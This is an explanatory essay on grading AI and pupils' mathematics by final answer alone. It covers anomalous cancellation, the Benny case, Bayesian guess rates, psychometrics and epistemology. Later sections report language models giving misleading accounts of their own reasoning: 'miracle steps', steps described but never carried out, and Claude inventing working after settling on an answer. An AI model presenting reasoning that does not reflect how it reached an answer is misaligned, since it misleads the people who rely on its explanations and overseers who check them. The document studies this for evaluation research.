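# Outcome-only grading and correct answers reached by unreliable reasoning

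## Marking the answer and marking the reasoning

Outcome grading marks a solution only by whether its final answer is correct, while process grading marks it by whether each step of the written reasoning is valid. A multiple-choice paper is graded by outcome, and an examiner who gives marks for the working in a geometry paper is grading the process. The same choice arises with AI language models, which generate text and usually write out some working before they answer a mathematics problem. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI laboratory DeepMind, compared the two approaches. One reason for the comparison was evidence that models trained only to get answers right could do so with faulty working.

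Reasoning is sound when every step follows from the problem and the earlier steps. A heuristic often gives the right result but doesn't guarantee it. For example, someone might call any number above 7 prime if it isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. This rule works up to 120 but fails at 121, which is 11 × 11. Two people can both use it to answer correctly that 97 is prime, but the one who can explain why 121 is the first exception is reasoning soundly, while the one who has only noticed that the rule tends to work is using a heuristic.

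A false positive is a solution with a right final answer and unsound reasoning. A grader who looks only at the answer accepts it.

### The four cases

Answers can be right or wrong and reasoning can be sound or unsound, which gives four combinations. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, set them out as a two-by-two grid. Here it is for a pupil who has to simplify a fraction:

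| | Right final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Divides the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 and writes 1/4 | Divides by 16, finds 1/4, then miscopies it onto the answer line as 1/14 |
| **Unsound reasoning** | Crosses out the 6 in 16/64 and writes 1/4 (a false positive) | Crosses out the 2 in 12/24 and writes 1/4 |

A solver can reason soundly and still give a wrong answer. Because a sound argument establishes its conclusion, the slip has to come after the argument is finished, as when the solver copies the wrong option from a multiple-choice list. Rounding can also produce a wrong answer, and the survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists small numerical deviations among the reasons graders penalise correct working.

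An outcome grader can tell the columns of the grid apart but not the rows. This leads to two kinds of mistake, one harder to correct than the other. Uesato and colleagues point out that anyone with the correct answers can filter out solutions that end in wrong ones. Faulty working that ends in a right answer passes that filter, and someone has to read the steps to find it.

How serious an error must be for the reasoning to count as unsound is partly a matter of convention. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, allowed their human markers to overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, were stricter. They count a solution as a false positive if it finds x = −5 when x is actually 5, even if the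 question asks only for the absolute value of x. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, went further and failed every step that relies on an earlier mistake, even if the step would otherwise be correct. False-positive rates from studies with different conventions are therefore not directly comparable.

### A rule that works for four fractions

The pupil who crosses out the 6 in 16/64 is following the rule that if the last digit of the top number equals the first digit of the bottom number, both can be crossed out. When this gives the right answer, mathematicians call it anomalous cancellation, and they can find every such case.

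Write the fraction as (10a + b)/(10b + c), where a, b and c are digits from 1 to 9 and b is the digit the pupil strikes out. The rule gives a/c. It is right exactly when

(10a + b)/(10b + c) = a/c.

Multiplying out gives 10ac + bc = 10ab + ac, and taking ac from both sides leaves

9ac + bc = 10ab.

Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, study the general form of this equation, for numbers written in any base. In base ten a short argument finds every solution. The equation rearranges to b(10a − c) = 9ac, so 9 divides b(10a − c). Since 10a − c is just 9a more than a − c, 9 also divides b(a − c). The rest depends on b:

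- If b is not a multiple of 3, then 9 divides a − c. Two digits from 1 to 9 differ by at most 8, so a = c, and the equation then forces b to equal them both.
- If b = 3, the equation becomes c(3a + 1) = 10a. Trying the nine values of a gives only a = c = 3.
- If b = 6, it becomes c(3a + 2) = 20a. The values of a that work are 1, 2 and 6, which give 16/64, 26/65 and 66/66.
- If b = 9, it becomes c(a + 1) = 10a. The values of a that work are 1, 4 and 9, which give 19/95, 49/98 and 99/99.

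Fractions whose digits are all equal are trivial. For example, the rule turns 66/66 into 6/6, and both equal 1. There are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 ways to choose the three digits, and 9 of them are trivial. Of the other 720, the rule gives the right answer for four: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation* gives the same list.

Suppose a teacher sets a test of those four fractions. The pupil crosses out digits and gets full marks, provided the teacher accepts 4/8 instead of 1/2 for 49/98. If the teacher instead draws four fractions at random from the 720, the pupil scores zero about 98 times in 100. The pupil reasons the same way in both tests, so the probability that a right answer came from sound reasoning depends on the choice of questions as well as on the pupil.

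The four successes come from the base in which the numbers are written, not from the numbers' sizes. Saha and colleagues prove that in a prime base, such as base seven, the rule has no successes beyond the trivial ones.

Even people who know better can miss a false positive of this sort. The lecturer Haim Shapira once arrived at 16/64 in a probability course for engineers and simplified it by cancelling the 6s. More than a minute and a half passed before any student commented, according to Doron Zeilberger's foreword to Ekhad (2017), *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations*.

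### Benny

The four-fraction test is artificial, but in the early 1970s S. H. Erlwanger, an education researcher at the University of Illinois, found something close to it in a real classroom and described it in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (1973). In Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), according to Penn State World Campus course notes, pupils worked alone through cards or booklets and took mastery tests to move on. An aide marked the work against an answer key, and 80 percent was enough to pass.

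Benny was twelve and had used the program since second grade. His teacher thought him one of her best pupils, and he was among the few who had completed the most units in the class. Erlwanger had come to help struggling children, so Benny was not an obvious subject. But when they talked about his work, Erlwanger found that Benny had built up a private system of rules.

To calculate with decimals, he treated the digits as whole numbers, then gave his answer as many decimal places as there were in the whole question. This is the standard method for multiplication, and it gave him .7 × .5 = .35 and 8 × .4 = 3.2. He also used it for addition, where it gave him .3 + .4 = .07 and 4 + 1.6 = 2.0. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the top and bottom numbers and put in a point, so 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4 all became 1.5. He knew that different fractions came out the same and saw nothing wrong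 with it, explaining that fractions had "100 different kinds of rules".

A page of decimal multiplications would have revealed none of this, just as the test of four fractions does not reveal that the pupil is crossing out digits. Benny had a second way to pass. When he scored below 80 percent, he looked for the pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit.

Benny's correct answers were also sometimes marked wrong. The key listed only one answer to each question, so if he wrote 2/4 where the key had 1/2, the aide marked him wrong. Benny knew that the two were equal. He concluded that his answers were right "no matter what the key says", which made it easy to dismiss the marks against his real mistakes as the same kind of mismatch. When Erlwanger suggested that finding answers was like a game, Benny agreed enthusiastically and called it a "wild goose chase".

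Benny's rules were hard to change. Erlwanger visited him twice a week for eight weeks and did remedial work with him. Five weeks later Benny could turn 29/10 into 2.9, but he still gave .07 for .3 + .4. He also accepted .7 for 3/10 + 4/10, because that question had no decimals in it. Measuring things made him doubt his rules more. He was 157.5 cm tall and a friend was 145.5 cm, and he knew that their heights added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule for written work gave 30.30.

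Erlwanger concluded that the program's tests rewarded "correct answers only regardless of how they were obtained". The case shows that a pupil can do well for years in a course full of tests while misunderstanding basic parts of it. It doesn't show how many pupils were like Benny. Erlwanger reports no scores for individual tests, so it is unclear how much of Benny's success came from rules that happened to work and how much from adjusting his answers. Besides the marking, Erlwanger blamed the fill-in-the-blank exercises and the solitary study, which meant that nobody asked Benny to explain his reasoning.

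### Why most AI tests mark the answer

Answer marking is the normal way to test AI systems in mathematics. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) observe that developers' announcements and technical reports present progress in reasoning as exact-match accuracy or as pass@1, the share of problems that a model gets right in a single attempt. A reported reasoning score therefore often measures only whether the answers are correct. The researchers object that such a score does little to explain why a model succeeded on one problem and failed on another.

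The first practical argument for outcome-only grading is that it is cheap. Wang and colleagues criticise the method but still call it "efficient, inexpensive, and fully automated". In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, every answer is a whole number, so a program can mark a solution by comparing two strings of digits. Marking the reasoning by hand is much slower. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues had mathematically trained annotators check 200 AI solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, 1,860 steps in all. This took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, including several rounds of review. Easier problems would take less time, but a developer who wants marks for millions of solutions during training cannot pay people to read them.

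Answer marking is also more objective, because two people who compare a number with a key will nearly always agree, while people judging an argument may not. Uesato and colleagues had more than one rater check the steps in solutions with right answers. For one of their models, 7.9 percent of these solutions had a faulty step if both raters had to find the fault, and 31.7 percent did if one was enough. With a gap that large, a developer could easily miss an improvement in reasoning from one model to the next.

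Outcome-only grading also leaves the solver free to choose a method. A pupil can simplify 16/64 by dividing top and bottom by 16, by halving both four times, or by working out that 64 is four times 16, and an outcome grader treats all of these alike. A process grader with one model solution in mind may mark down a valid but unfamiliar route. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied this idea in training. The company rewarded its model for correct final answers and for putting its working and its answer in the required format, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. It hypothesised that reasoning patterns set by people might keep the model from exploring better ones. However, an outcome grader also accepts the answer of a pupil who simply crosses out the 6s, because a grader who does not look at the method cannot favour good new methods over bad ones.

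All of these advantages require a short answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a reward for final answers cannot be applied to theorem proving, where the problem may have no numerical answer and the grader has to judge the derivation. For example, a student asked to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational already knows the conclusion, so they can earn marks only for the argument.

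## What a right answer shows about the reasoning behind it

The pupil who crosses out digits gets full marks on one test of four fractions and almost certainly zero on another. So to judge the reasoning behind a right answer, a grader needs to know how often solvers reason soundly on that kind of question, and how often those who don't still get it right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, combines these two rates.

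Let s be the share of attempts that reason soundly, and p the chance that such an attempt gives the right answer. This chance can be below 1, because a solver can miscopy a correct result. Let g be the guess rate, the chance that an attempt without sound reasoning still gives the right answer. Then a share sp of all attempts is both sound and right, and a share (1 − s)g is unsound but right. Every right answer belongs to one of these groups, so

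P(sound | right) = sp / (sp + (1 − s)g).

The left-hand side is the probability that the reasoning was sound, given that the answer is right. Suppose 1,000 pupils try a question, with s = 0.3 and p = 0.9. Of the 300 who reason soundly, 270 get it right. How many of the other 700 join them depends on the guess rate:

| How the other 700 answer | Guess rate g | Sound and right | Unsound but right | P(sound given right) |
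|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick blindly from four options | 0.25 | 270 | 175 | 0.61 |
| Pick blindly from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | 270 | 0.7 | 0.997 |
| Use an informed shortcut | 0.4 | 270 | 280 | 0.49 |

With the shortcut, just over half of the right answers are false positives. Wang and colleagues define the false positive rate this way, as a fraction of right answers rather than of all attempts.

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. Before seeing the answer, the odds that an attempt is sound are s to 1 − s. A right answer multiplies them by p/g, which is 3.6 for the four options, 900 for the thousand numbers and 2.25 for the shortcut. If the shortcut works as often as sound reasoning, p/g is 1 and a right answer is no evidence of which method was used.

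The share of right answers that rest on sound reasoning also depends on how many pupils reason soundly. If a question is so hard that only 3 percent do, while blind guessing among four options is still right a quarter of the time, only about 10 percent of the right answers are sound. Wang and colleagues had people check the solutions of Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, an open mathematical model from 2024, and found that its false positive rate rose with the difficulty of the test. This may be partly because sound reasoning is rarer on hard questions.

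### Why a large choice of answers is not enough

In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A blind guess has one chance in a thousand of being right, but few solvers have to guess blindly. A pupil who can't do long multiplication, for example, can still narrow down 17 × 23. The last digits, 7 and 3, multiply to 21, so the answer ends in 1, and it should be near 20 × 20 = 400. That leaves 381, 391 (the right answer), 401 and 411 as likely candidates. A pupil who picks one of them at random has a guess rate of 0.25, the same as on a multiple-choice question with four options.

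The fraction 16/64 is a more extreme case. A pupil asked to simplify it could write down any of infinitely many fractions, but one who crosses out the 6s always gets 1/4, which is correct. The guess rate depends on what the solver knows and how well the question happens to suit the shortcut. It can be calculated by counting the possible answers only if the solver picks among all of them at random.

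The wrong options on a multiple-choice test can raise or lower the guess rate. Han (2012), in *Fixing the c Parameter in the Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, gives the example of a candidate asked how many primes are less than 20. The answer is 8, but the candidate thinks that 1 is prime and counts 9. If the options are 7, 8, 9, 18 and "none of above", the candidate picks 9 and is wrong. If they are 0, 1, 8, 20 and 190, the candidate can't find 9, rules out the other numbers as absurd and picks 8. Both versions have five options and the candidate makes the same mistake on each, but the second produces a false positive.

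### More tries and more questions

AI developers often let a model try the same problem many times. One common measure is pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts has the right answer. Suppose a model can't reason soundly about a problem but guesses the right answer on 2 percent of attempts. The chance that 64 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^64, or about 0.27, so at least one attempt is right about 73 percent of the time. With 256 attempts, the figure is over 99 percent.

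A right answer is much weaker evidence of sound reasoning when a model gets many tries. Suppose one model always guesses and is right 2 percent of the time. A better model reasons soundly on 30 percent of its attempts, is right on 90 percent of those, and guesses at the same 2 percent rate on the rest. On a single try, the better model is right about 28 percent of the time, 14 times as often as the guessing model. With 64 tries, the better model almost always gets at least one right answer, but the guessing model does too about 73 percent of the time, so the ratio falls to about 1.4 to 1.

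The 73 percent is an upper limit for a set of problems with an average guess rate of 2 percent. If the model's shortcut has a 4 percent chance of producing the right answer on half the problems and no chance on the others, the average is still 2 percent, but 64 tries produce at least one right answer on only 46 percent of the problems, because more tries don't help where the shortcut can never work.

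Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct on AIME problems and scored it in two ways. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of N solutions reaches the right answer, while best-of-N counts only the solution that a second model scores highest. The model got many more right answers under pass@N, but also had a much higher false positive rate. When human markers threw out the solutions with faulty reasoning, the gap between the two methods shrank. An automatic pass@N score can therefore overstate how many problems a model could solve with sound reasoning if someone picked out its best attempt.

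Requiring right answers to several different questions makes a shortcut less likely to pass. If a shortcut gets each question right with probability g, independently of the others, it gets all k right with probability g^k. With g = 0.25 and five questions, that is about one in a thousand. A pupil who reasons soundly and has a 0.9 chance on each question still gets all five right 59 percent of the time, so a perfect score strongly favours sound reasoning over the shortcut.

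Independence is hard to achieve, however. Benny's rule for placing the decimal point worked for the same reason in every multiplication, so five correct answers would have revealed little more about his reasoning than one. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, a 1952 review from the Educational Testing Service, lists the lack of independence between questions among the weaknesses of the usual mathematical model of guessing. Tests built from variants, which change a problem so that a remembered answer no longer fits, are meant to make a shortcut fail on at least some of the questions.

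### How educational testing deals with guessing

One traditional remedy takes points away for wrong answers. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the formula as

score = R − W/(C − 1),

where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options per question. Blanks count as neither right nor wrong. Someone who guesses blindly among four options should be right once for every three misses, so for every three wrong answers the examiner takes back one point as probably lucky. A candidate who guesses blindly on 40 such questions can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0.

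The correction is exact, on average, only for blind guessing. In one of Frary's examples, a candidate can rule out one of the four options on each of 15 questions and guesses among the other three. On average, 5 guesses are right and 10 are wrong, for a gain of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points. A solver with guess rate g gains an average of (Cg − 1)/(C − 1) points per question, which is zero only when g equals 1/C. The informed shortcut with g = 0.4 gains 0.2 points per question on a four-option test, or 10 points over 50 questions. The pupil who crosses out digits on the test of four fractions loses no points, because the correction deducts points only for wrong answers and the pupil has none.

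Examiners once told candidates not to guess if they were unsure. The psychometrician Frederick Davis pointed out in 1967 that candidates who ignored this instruction were likely to score higher than equally able ones who obeyed it. According to Frary, most instructions now encourage candidates to guess if they can rule out an option, and studies have generally found that correcting for guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers has minimal benefits and drawbacks. If all the candidates or AI models being ranked answer every question, the correction can't change their ranking, because those with more right answers also have fewer wrong ones.

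In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (1974), Frederic Lord called the assumption that candidates either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". He still found correcting scores for guessing clearly superior to counting right answers if a different assumption held, and he wanted researchers to test that assumption.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models of test answers, treats guessing as a feature of each question. Harris (1989), in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, gives the version with three parameters. The chance that a candidate of ability θ answers correctly is

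P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−1.7a(θ − b)]).

Here b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply it separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. The parameter c is the chance that a candidate of very low ability answers correctly, and is typically below 0.3. In Harris's example, a question has a = 1.12, b = 1.21 and c = 0.12, and a candidate with θ = 1, one standard deviation above average, has a 47 percent chance of getting it right.

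This formula has the same structure as the total number of right answers in Bayes' rule. Suppose the fraction 1/(1 + exp[−1.7a(θ − b)]) is the share of candidates who can solve the question and always get it right, and c is the rate at which the rest guess correctly. In Harris's example, 40 percent of candidates with θ = 1 can solve it and another 7 percent guess correctly, so about 85 percent of the right answers at that level would come from candidates who solved the question.

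But c is not really the guess rate of everyone who fails to solve the question. As Han explains, Lord noticed that estimates of c were often lower than blind guessing would give, probably because weaker candidates choose attractive wrong options. A candidate with partial knowledge may do much better than c. Han proposes setting c to 1/C and counting any logical approach, including ruling out options, as problem solving. That may suit an exam of general proficiency, but it treats an informed shortcut as ability. Examiners fit these models to marks for right and wrong answers, so if a shortcut and a sound method earn the same marks on every question, the models can't distinguish them, whatever their parameters.

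### The road to Larissa

A grader with an answer key may wonder why the reasoning should matter as well. Plato raised a similar problem in the *Meno* (available in English from the Perseus Digital Library). Socrates compares a guide who knows the way to the town of Larissa with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. He argues that they are equally good guides.

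Meno objects that the guide with knowledge will always find the right way, while the one with only an opinion will sometimes miss it. Socrates replies that a guide whose opinion is right will be right for as long as he holds it. Meno wonders why people value knowledge more. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless someone tied them down. He says true opinions are as useful as knowledge while they last, but they don't stay in the mind until a person works out why they are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* illustrates this with a road that at first seems to lead the wrong way. A traveller who merely believes it is the right road may lose confidence and turn back.

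Reliabilism is the theory that knowledge is true belief from a reliable process, meaning one that usually produces true beliefs. Zagzebski (2003), in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, argues that reliability can't be what makes knowledge better than true belief. A reliable espresso machine is good because espresso is good, but a tasty cup is no better for having come from a reliable machine, and a true belief likewise gains nothing from a reliable source. Jonathan Kvanvig makes the same point about art: if an object is beautiful, being likely to be beautiful adds nothing to its aesthetic value. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth swamps the value of reliability. Applied to grading, the argument implies that a right answer is no better for having come from a sound method.

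Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, reply that a reliable method makes future true beliefs more likely. They imagine a driver who has to take the correct turn at two forks to reach Larissa on time, with only a navigation system to help. The system gives the right direction at the first fork. If it is reliable, it will probably be right at the second fork too, but if it was right by luck, the driver has much less reason to expect that. The driver with the reliable system is therefore better off, even though the first answer is equally true in both cases.

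*In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (Olsson, 2009) discusses Kvanvig's response, an example about chocolate. For someone who wants chocolate, a list of shops that sell it and are also likely to sell it would be no more useful than a list of shops that sell it. Olsson answers that the example leaves out the future, because a person who found the shops through a reliable website can use the site again the next time they want chocolate.

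Goldman and Olsson's reply depends on four conditions, which they think usually hold:

- The person will face similar problems again.
- The method will still be available.
- The person will use it again.
- It will still be reliable.

Brown (2012), in *The Utility of Knowledge*, imagines two people, Dee and Dum, who have died and so have no more problems to face. They held the same beliefs all their lives, and every one was true. Dee used a reliable method, while Dum consulted an astrologer and was incredibly lucky. If true beliefs are all that matters, their lives were equally good in this respect, although Brown expects many people to feel that Dee's was better. He concludes that Goldman and Olsson's reply only partly succeeds, because it explains why a reliable method is worth having while some answers are still uncertain, but not why it would be worth having once all of them are certain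 to be right.

This is a serious gap in a theory of why knowledge is always valuable, but it matters less for grading. Teachers and AI developers usually set a question to find out how the pupil or model will do on other questions, rather than because they need the answer. For that purpose, it is enough that sound reasoning is a sign of more right answers on those questions.

### This answer and the next one

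A grader may want to know whether an answer is right, or whether the method behind it would give a right answer next time. An answer key shows whether the answer is right but gives only indirect evidence about the method. Brown describes an examiner with two students who both got the first question right. The examiner knows that one used a sound method, while the other may have guessed. The examiner can reasonably expect the student with the sound method to do better on the second question.

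The earlier numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose again that 30 percent of pupils reason soundly, and that each pupil sticks to the same approach. The sound reasoners get 90 percent of questions right, and the others guess blindly among four options. Before seeing any work, the examiner should give a randomly chosen pupil a 44.5 percent chance of getting a question right. After one right answer, the chance of another rises to about 64 percent. If the examiner also reads the working, that chance becomes 90 percent when the reasoning is sound and 25 percent when it is not.

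These figures depend on Goldman and Olsson's condition that the solver uses the same method again. A language model can produce a different solution each time it tries a problem. If a model reasons soundly on a random 30 percent of its attempts, each new attempt has a 44.5 percent chance of being right, and a grader who knows the 30 percent rate learns nothing more about the next attempt from seeing one sound solution. A grader who doesn't know the rate has to check the reasoning in many solutions to estimate it.

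The swamping argument also assumes that the answer is right. Brown points out that someone choosing between two cups of coffee has good reason to prefer the one from the reliable machine until they learn that both taste equally good. People who ask an AI model a new question usually have no answer key, like someone who has not yet tasted the coffee, so the method's reliability is part of their evidence that the answer is right.

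## How AI models reach right answers by unsound reasoning, and how often

The guess rate combines many different ways of reaching a right answer without sound reasoning into a single number. To identify them, Mang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by outcome reward, giving 1 point for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. They then collected four of its solutions to each of 170 contest problems. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted a list of typical faults, and four people with university training in mathematics used it to classify the false positives, adding any faults the list had missed.

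### Six kinds of false positive

The researchers ended up with six kinds, shown here with examples they give:

| Fault | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a condition that an operation needs | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0, when x turns out to be 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Finding a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, when the question asks for top plus bottom, which is 29 either way |
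| Generalizing from a few cases | 21 | Checking that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concluding that it always is |
| "Miracle steps" | 21 | Solving an equation to get x = −827, then writing the correct x = 73 on the next line |
| Unverified assumption | 18 | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest possible area happens to belong to an equilateral one |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 | Making two mistakes that cancel out |

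Some of these faults are more serious than others. A solver who divides by x without checking that it is nonzero may have left out only one line of a good argument, whereas no argument supports a miracle step.

When an unsound method reaches the right answer by coincidence, the coincidence can be hard to spot. In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model reversed the operations one at a time but counted each as a whole round, so it reversed six operations and undid only two rounds. Its answer of (−7, −1) was still right, because one round takes (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), and any even number of rounds returns a point to its starting position. With five rounds, the same method would have given (−7, 1) instead of the correct (7,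 3).

An unverified assumption can work for a less accidental reason. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, give the example of a function f with f(0) = 1008 that satisfies two conditions for every real number x:

f(x + 4) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1)

f(x + 12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x + 5)

The task is to find f(2016)/2016. The model assumed that f was quadratic, worked out its coefficients and got 504, which is correct. That assumption isn't given in the problem, and the answer can be proved without it. Applying the first condition at x, x + 4 and x + 8 and adding the results shows that f(x + 12) − f(x) is at most 6(x + 5). By the second condition, it is also at least 6(x + 5), so equality holds at each step and f(x + 4) = f(x) + 2(x + 1). Starting from f(0) and taking 504 steps of 4 gives f(2016) = 1008², and dividing by 2016 gives 504.

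The conditions fix f(2016) whatever the function does elsewhere, so any function that satisfies them, including a quadratic, gives the right answer. The same trick works on many exam questions. If a question has only one right answer, every case it allows must lead to that answer, so a solver can pick the easiest case without showing that the others agree.

In a mild case, another solution to the moving-point problem correctly showed that two rounds cancel out but contained a slip in the check of the result. Mang and colleagues count this as a false positive too, although the argument was complete before the slip.

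### Three faults in one solution

One of the researchers' examples combines several faults. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g, from the positive integers to the positive integers, such that for every n

f(n + 1) − g(n + 1) + 1 = f^(g(n)+1)(n) + g^(f(n))(n).

Here f^k(n) means f applied k times to n, so f^2(n) is f(f(n)). The only solution is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1.

The model first tried f(n) = n with g(n) = n. At n = 1 this makes the left side 1 and the right side 2, so it rejected the pair. Next it tried f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, which gives 2 on the left and 4 on the right. Then it tried f(n) = n with g(n) = 1, the correct pair, although nothing in its working led to it. Mang and colleagues call this a miracle step. The model checked the pair only at n = 1, where both sides are 2, and concluded that it worked in general.

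The model still had to show that there were no other solutions. It assumed that g(n) = 1, which reduces the equation to f^2(n) + 1 = f(n + 1). It then substituted f(n) = n and wrote n² + 1 = n + 1, treating f^2(n) as a square when it means f applied twice. This equation is false for every n above 1, so if the working had been correct, it would have ruled out the model's own answer, but the model concluded that its answer was the only one.

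The miracle step may not need a special explanation. The model was trying simple functions one after another, and a constant function is a natural third choice.

### Memory or informed guessing?

To investigate where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no working. They used beam search, which keeps track of the most probable outputs, to list its top 64 candidates. The list included the right answer for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the problem set. The figure was 83 percent for problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent for those with other kinds of false positive.

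The researchers infer that the model had probably memorized some answers during its initial training. When its working failed, it could jump to the remembered answer. They consider three other explanations:

- **Easy problems.** They think this unlikely, because even with written working the model solved fewer than 20 percent of the competition-level problems on a single attempt. But having the right answer somewhere among 64 candidates is much easier than giving it in one attempt.
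- **Blind guessing.** This can't account for the results. On the AIME, 64 different guesses between 0 and 999 would include the right answer only 6.4 percent of the time.
- **Informed guessing.** They think this can't be the main explanation, because the candidates covered wide ranges that differed from problem to problem, and the success rates were similar on a test with much more varied answers.

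Informed guessing is harder to dismiss than the paper suggests. For an AIME problem whose answer is 540, the candidate answers it lists include 480, 600, 840, 900, 960, 1080, 1200 and 1440. Nearly all the candidates are multiples of 12, as if the model had picked up something about the form of the answer. Several are above 999, the highest answer the AIME allows. This looks more like estimating the answer from the question than remembering it.

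The gap between 83 and 63 percent is also weak evidence. If the comparison used the 21 miracle-step solutions in the table, about four of them account for the whole gap. A model may also be more able to jump to the answer without an argument on problems whose answers are easy to guess. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link with memorization is only a correlation. Running the same test on variants, where only informed guessing could still work, would help settle the question.

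Some individual solutions are more suggestive. Wang and colleagues print one by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from 2024, to an AIME problem about pairs of subsets. Each of its seven steps describes a calculation, such as deriving a formula or simplifying it, but the model carries out none of them. It still gives the correct final answer, 245. Estimating would not have helped, because the question asks for the remainder when a sum is divided by 1,000. The model may have memorized the answer, but it could also have reached it by chance, since the researchers drew up to 256 solutions per problem.

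*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which a model referred to memory while solving a physics problem about the shape of a hanging elastic rope. After getting stuck on the forces, the model wrote that it would recall a known fact, gave the shape as a parabola and added "I've seen this". It then supplied a two-line justification, and its answer was right.

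### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

A model can also calculate an answer without writing down any steps. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined whether Llama3-8B and three other models answer questions such as 226 − 68 by following a general procedure, like the column subtraction that children learn, or by remembering the answers.

Researchers replaced the activity of one part of the model with that part's activity on a different question, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of the middle and later layers were enough for the model to get the arithmetic right. Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range.

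The rules find the answer only in combination. Suppose another rule favours results ending in 8, as the answer to 226 − 68 must. Within the range from 150 to 180, that leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule can favour 158. The pupil narrowed down 17 × 23 in the same way, but the model has enough rules to settle on one number. Nikankin and colleagues call the method a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a robust procedure nor memorize every answer.

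The researchers matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind. The match could be loose, because a neuron qualified if the questions that activated it overlapped by more than 60 percent with those the rule covered. They looked only at questions that the models answered correctly, and for Llama3-8B only at numbers up to 1,000.

In 2025, Anthropic studied how one of its Claude models adds numbers. According to a review of the study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model used learned heuristics and features that work like entries in a lookup table. One feature responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. In a different mathematics example, described in Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude settled on the final number first and then worked out steps that led to it. Those steps were not faithful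 reasoning because they didn't reflect how Claude arrived at the answer. A grader could find every step valid and still learn little about the method the model will use next time.

*Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarizes evidence that models represent numbers as combinations of waves. Slow waves give the approximate size of an answer, while fast ones help with remainders, such as the last digit. Errors in long additions are often off by one because noise in the model pushes a carry across the boundary between two digits. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language models develop similar wave patterns, but that models trained from scratch on simple additions can learn several strategies.

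Models don't have to use heuristics for arithmetic. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), researchers trained a small model on multiplication with numbers in a suitable format, and it learned to represent the carry explicitly. They see no conflict with the earlier findings, because large language models' training data never forced them to learn a systematic carry.

### Rates in models from 2024 and 2025

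Guo and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome rewards, on 146 contest problems with definite answers. Mathematics graduate students marked the reasoning, with three rounds of review. The models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of these (49.6 percent) came with sound reasoning.

The share of right answers with sound reasoning varied with the source of the problems. The reasoning was sound in 28 of 52 right answers on preliminary papers for the China Mathematical Olympiad, 30 of 52 on olympiad-style problems from an online forum, and none of 13 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Because the IMO sample was so small, the true rate there could still have been well above zero. If it were one in five, a sample of 13 right answers would include none with sound reasoning about 5 percent of the time.

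Wang and colleagues tested whether choosing among many solutions would eliminate false positives, using best-of-N and several other methods, including a search that builds solutions step by step. Drawing more solutions generally increased the share of right answers, but human markers still found false positives however many the model drew. Larger models didn't always have lower false positive rates. On AIME problems, a mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than the general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

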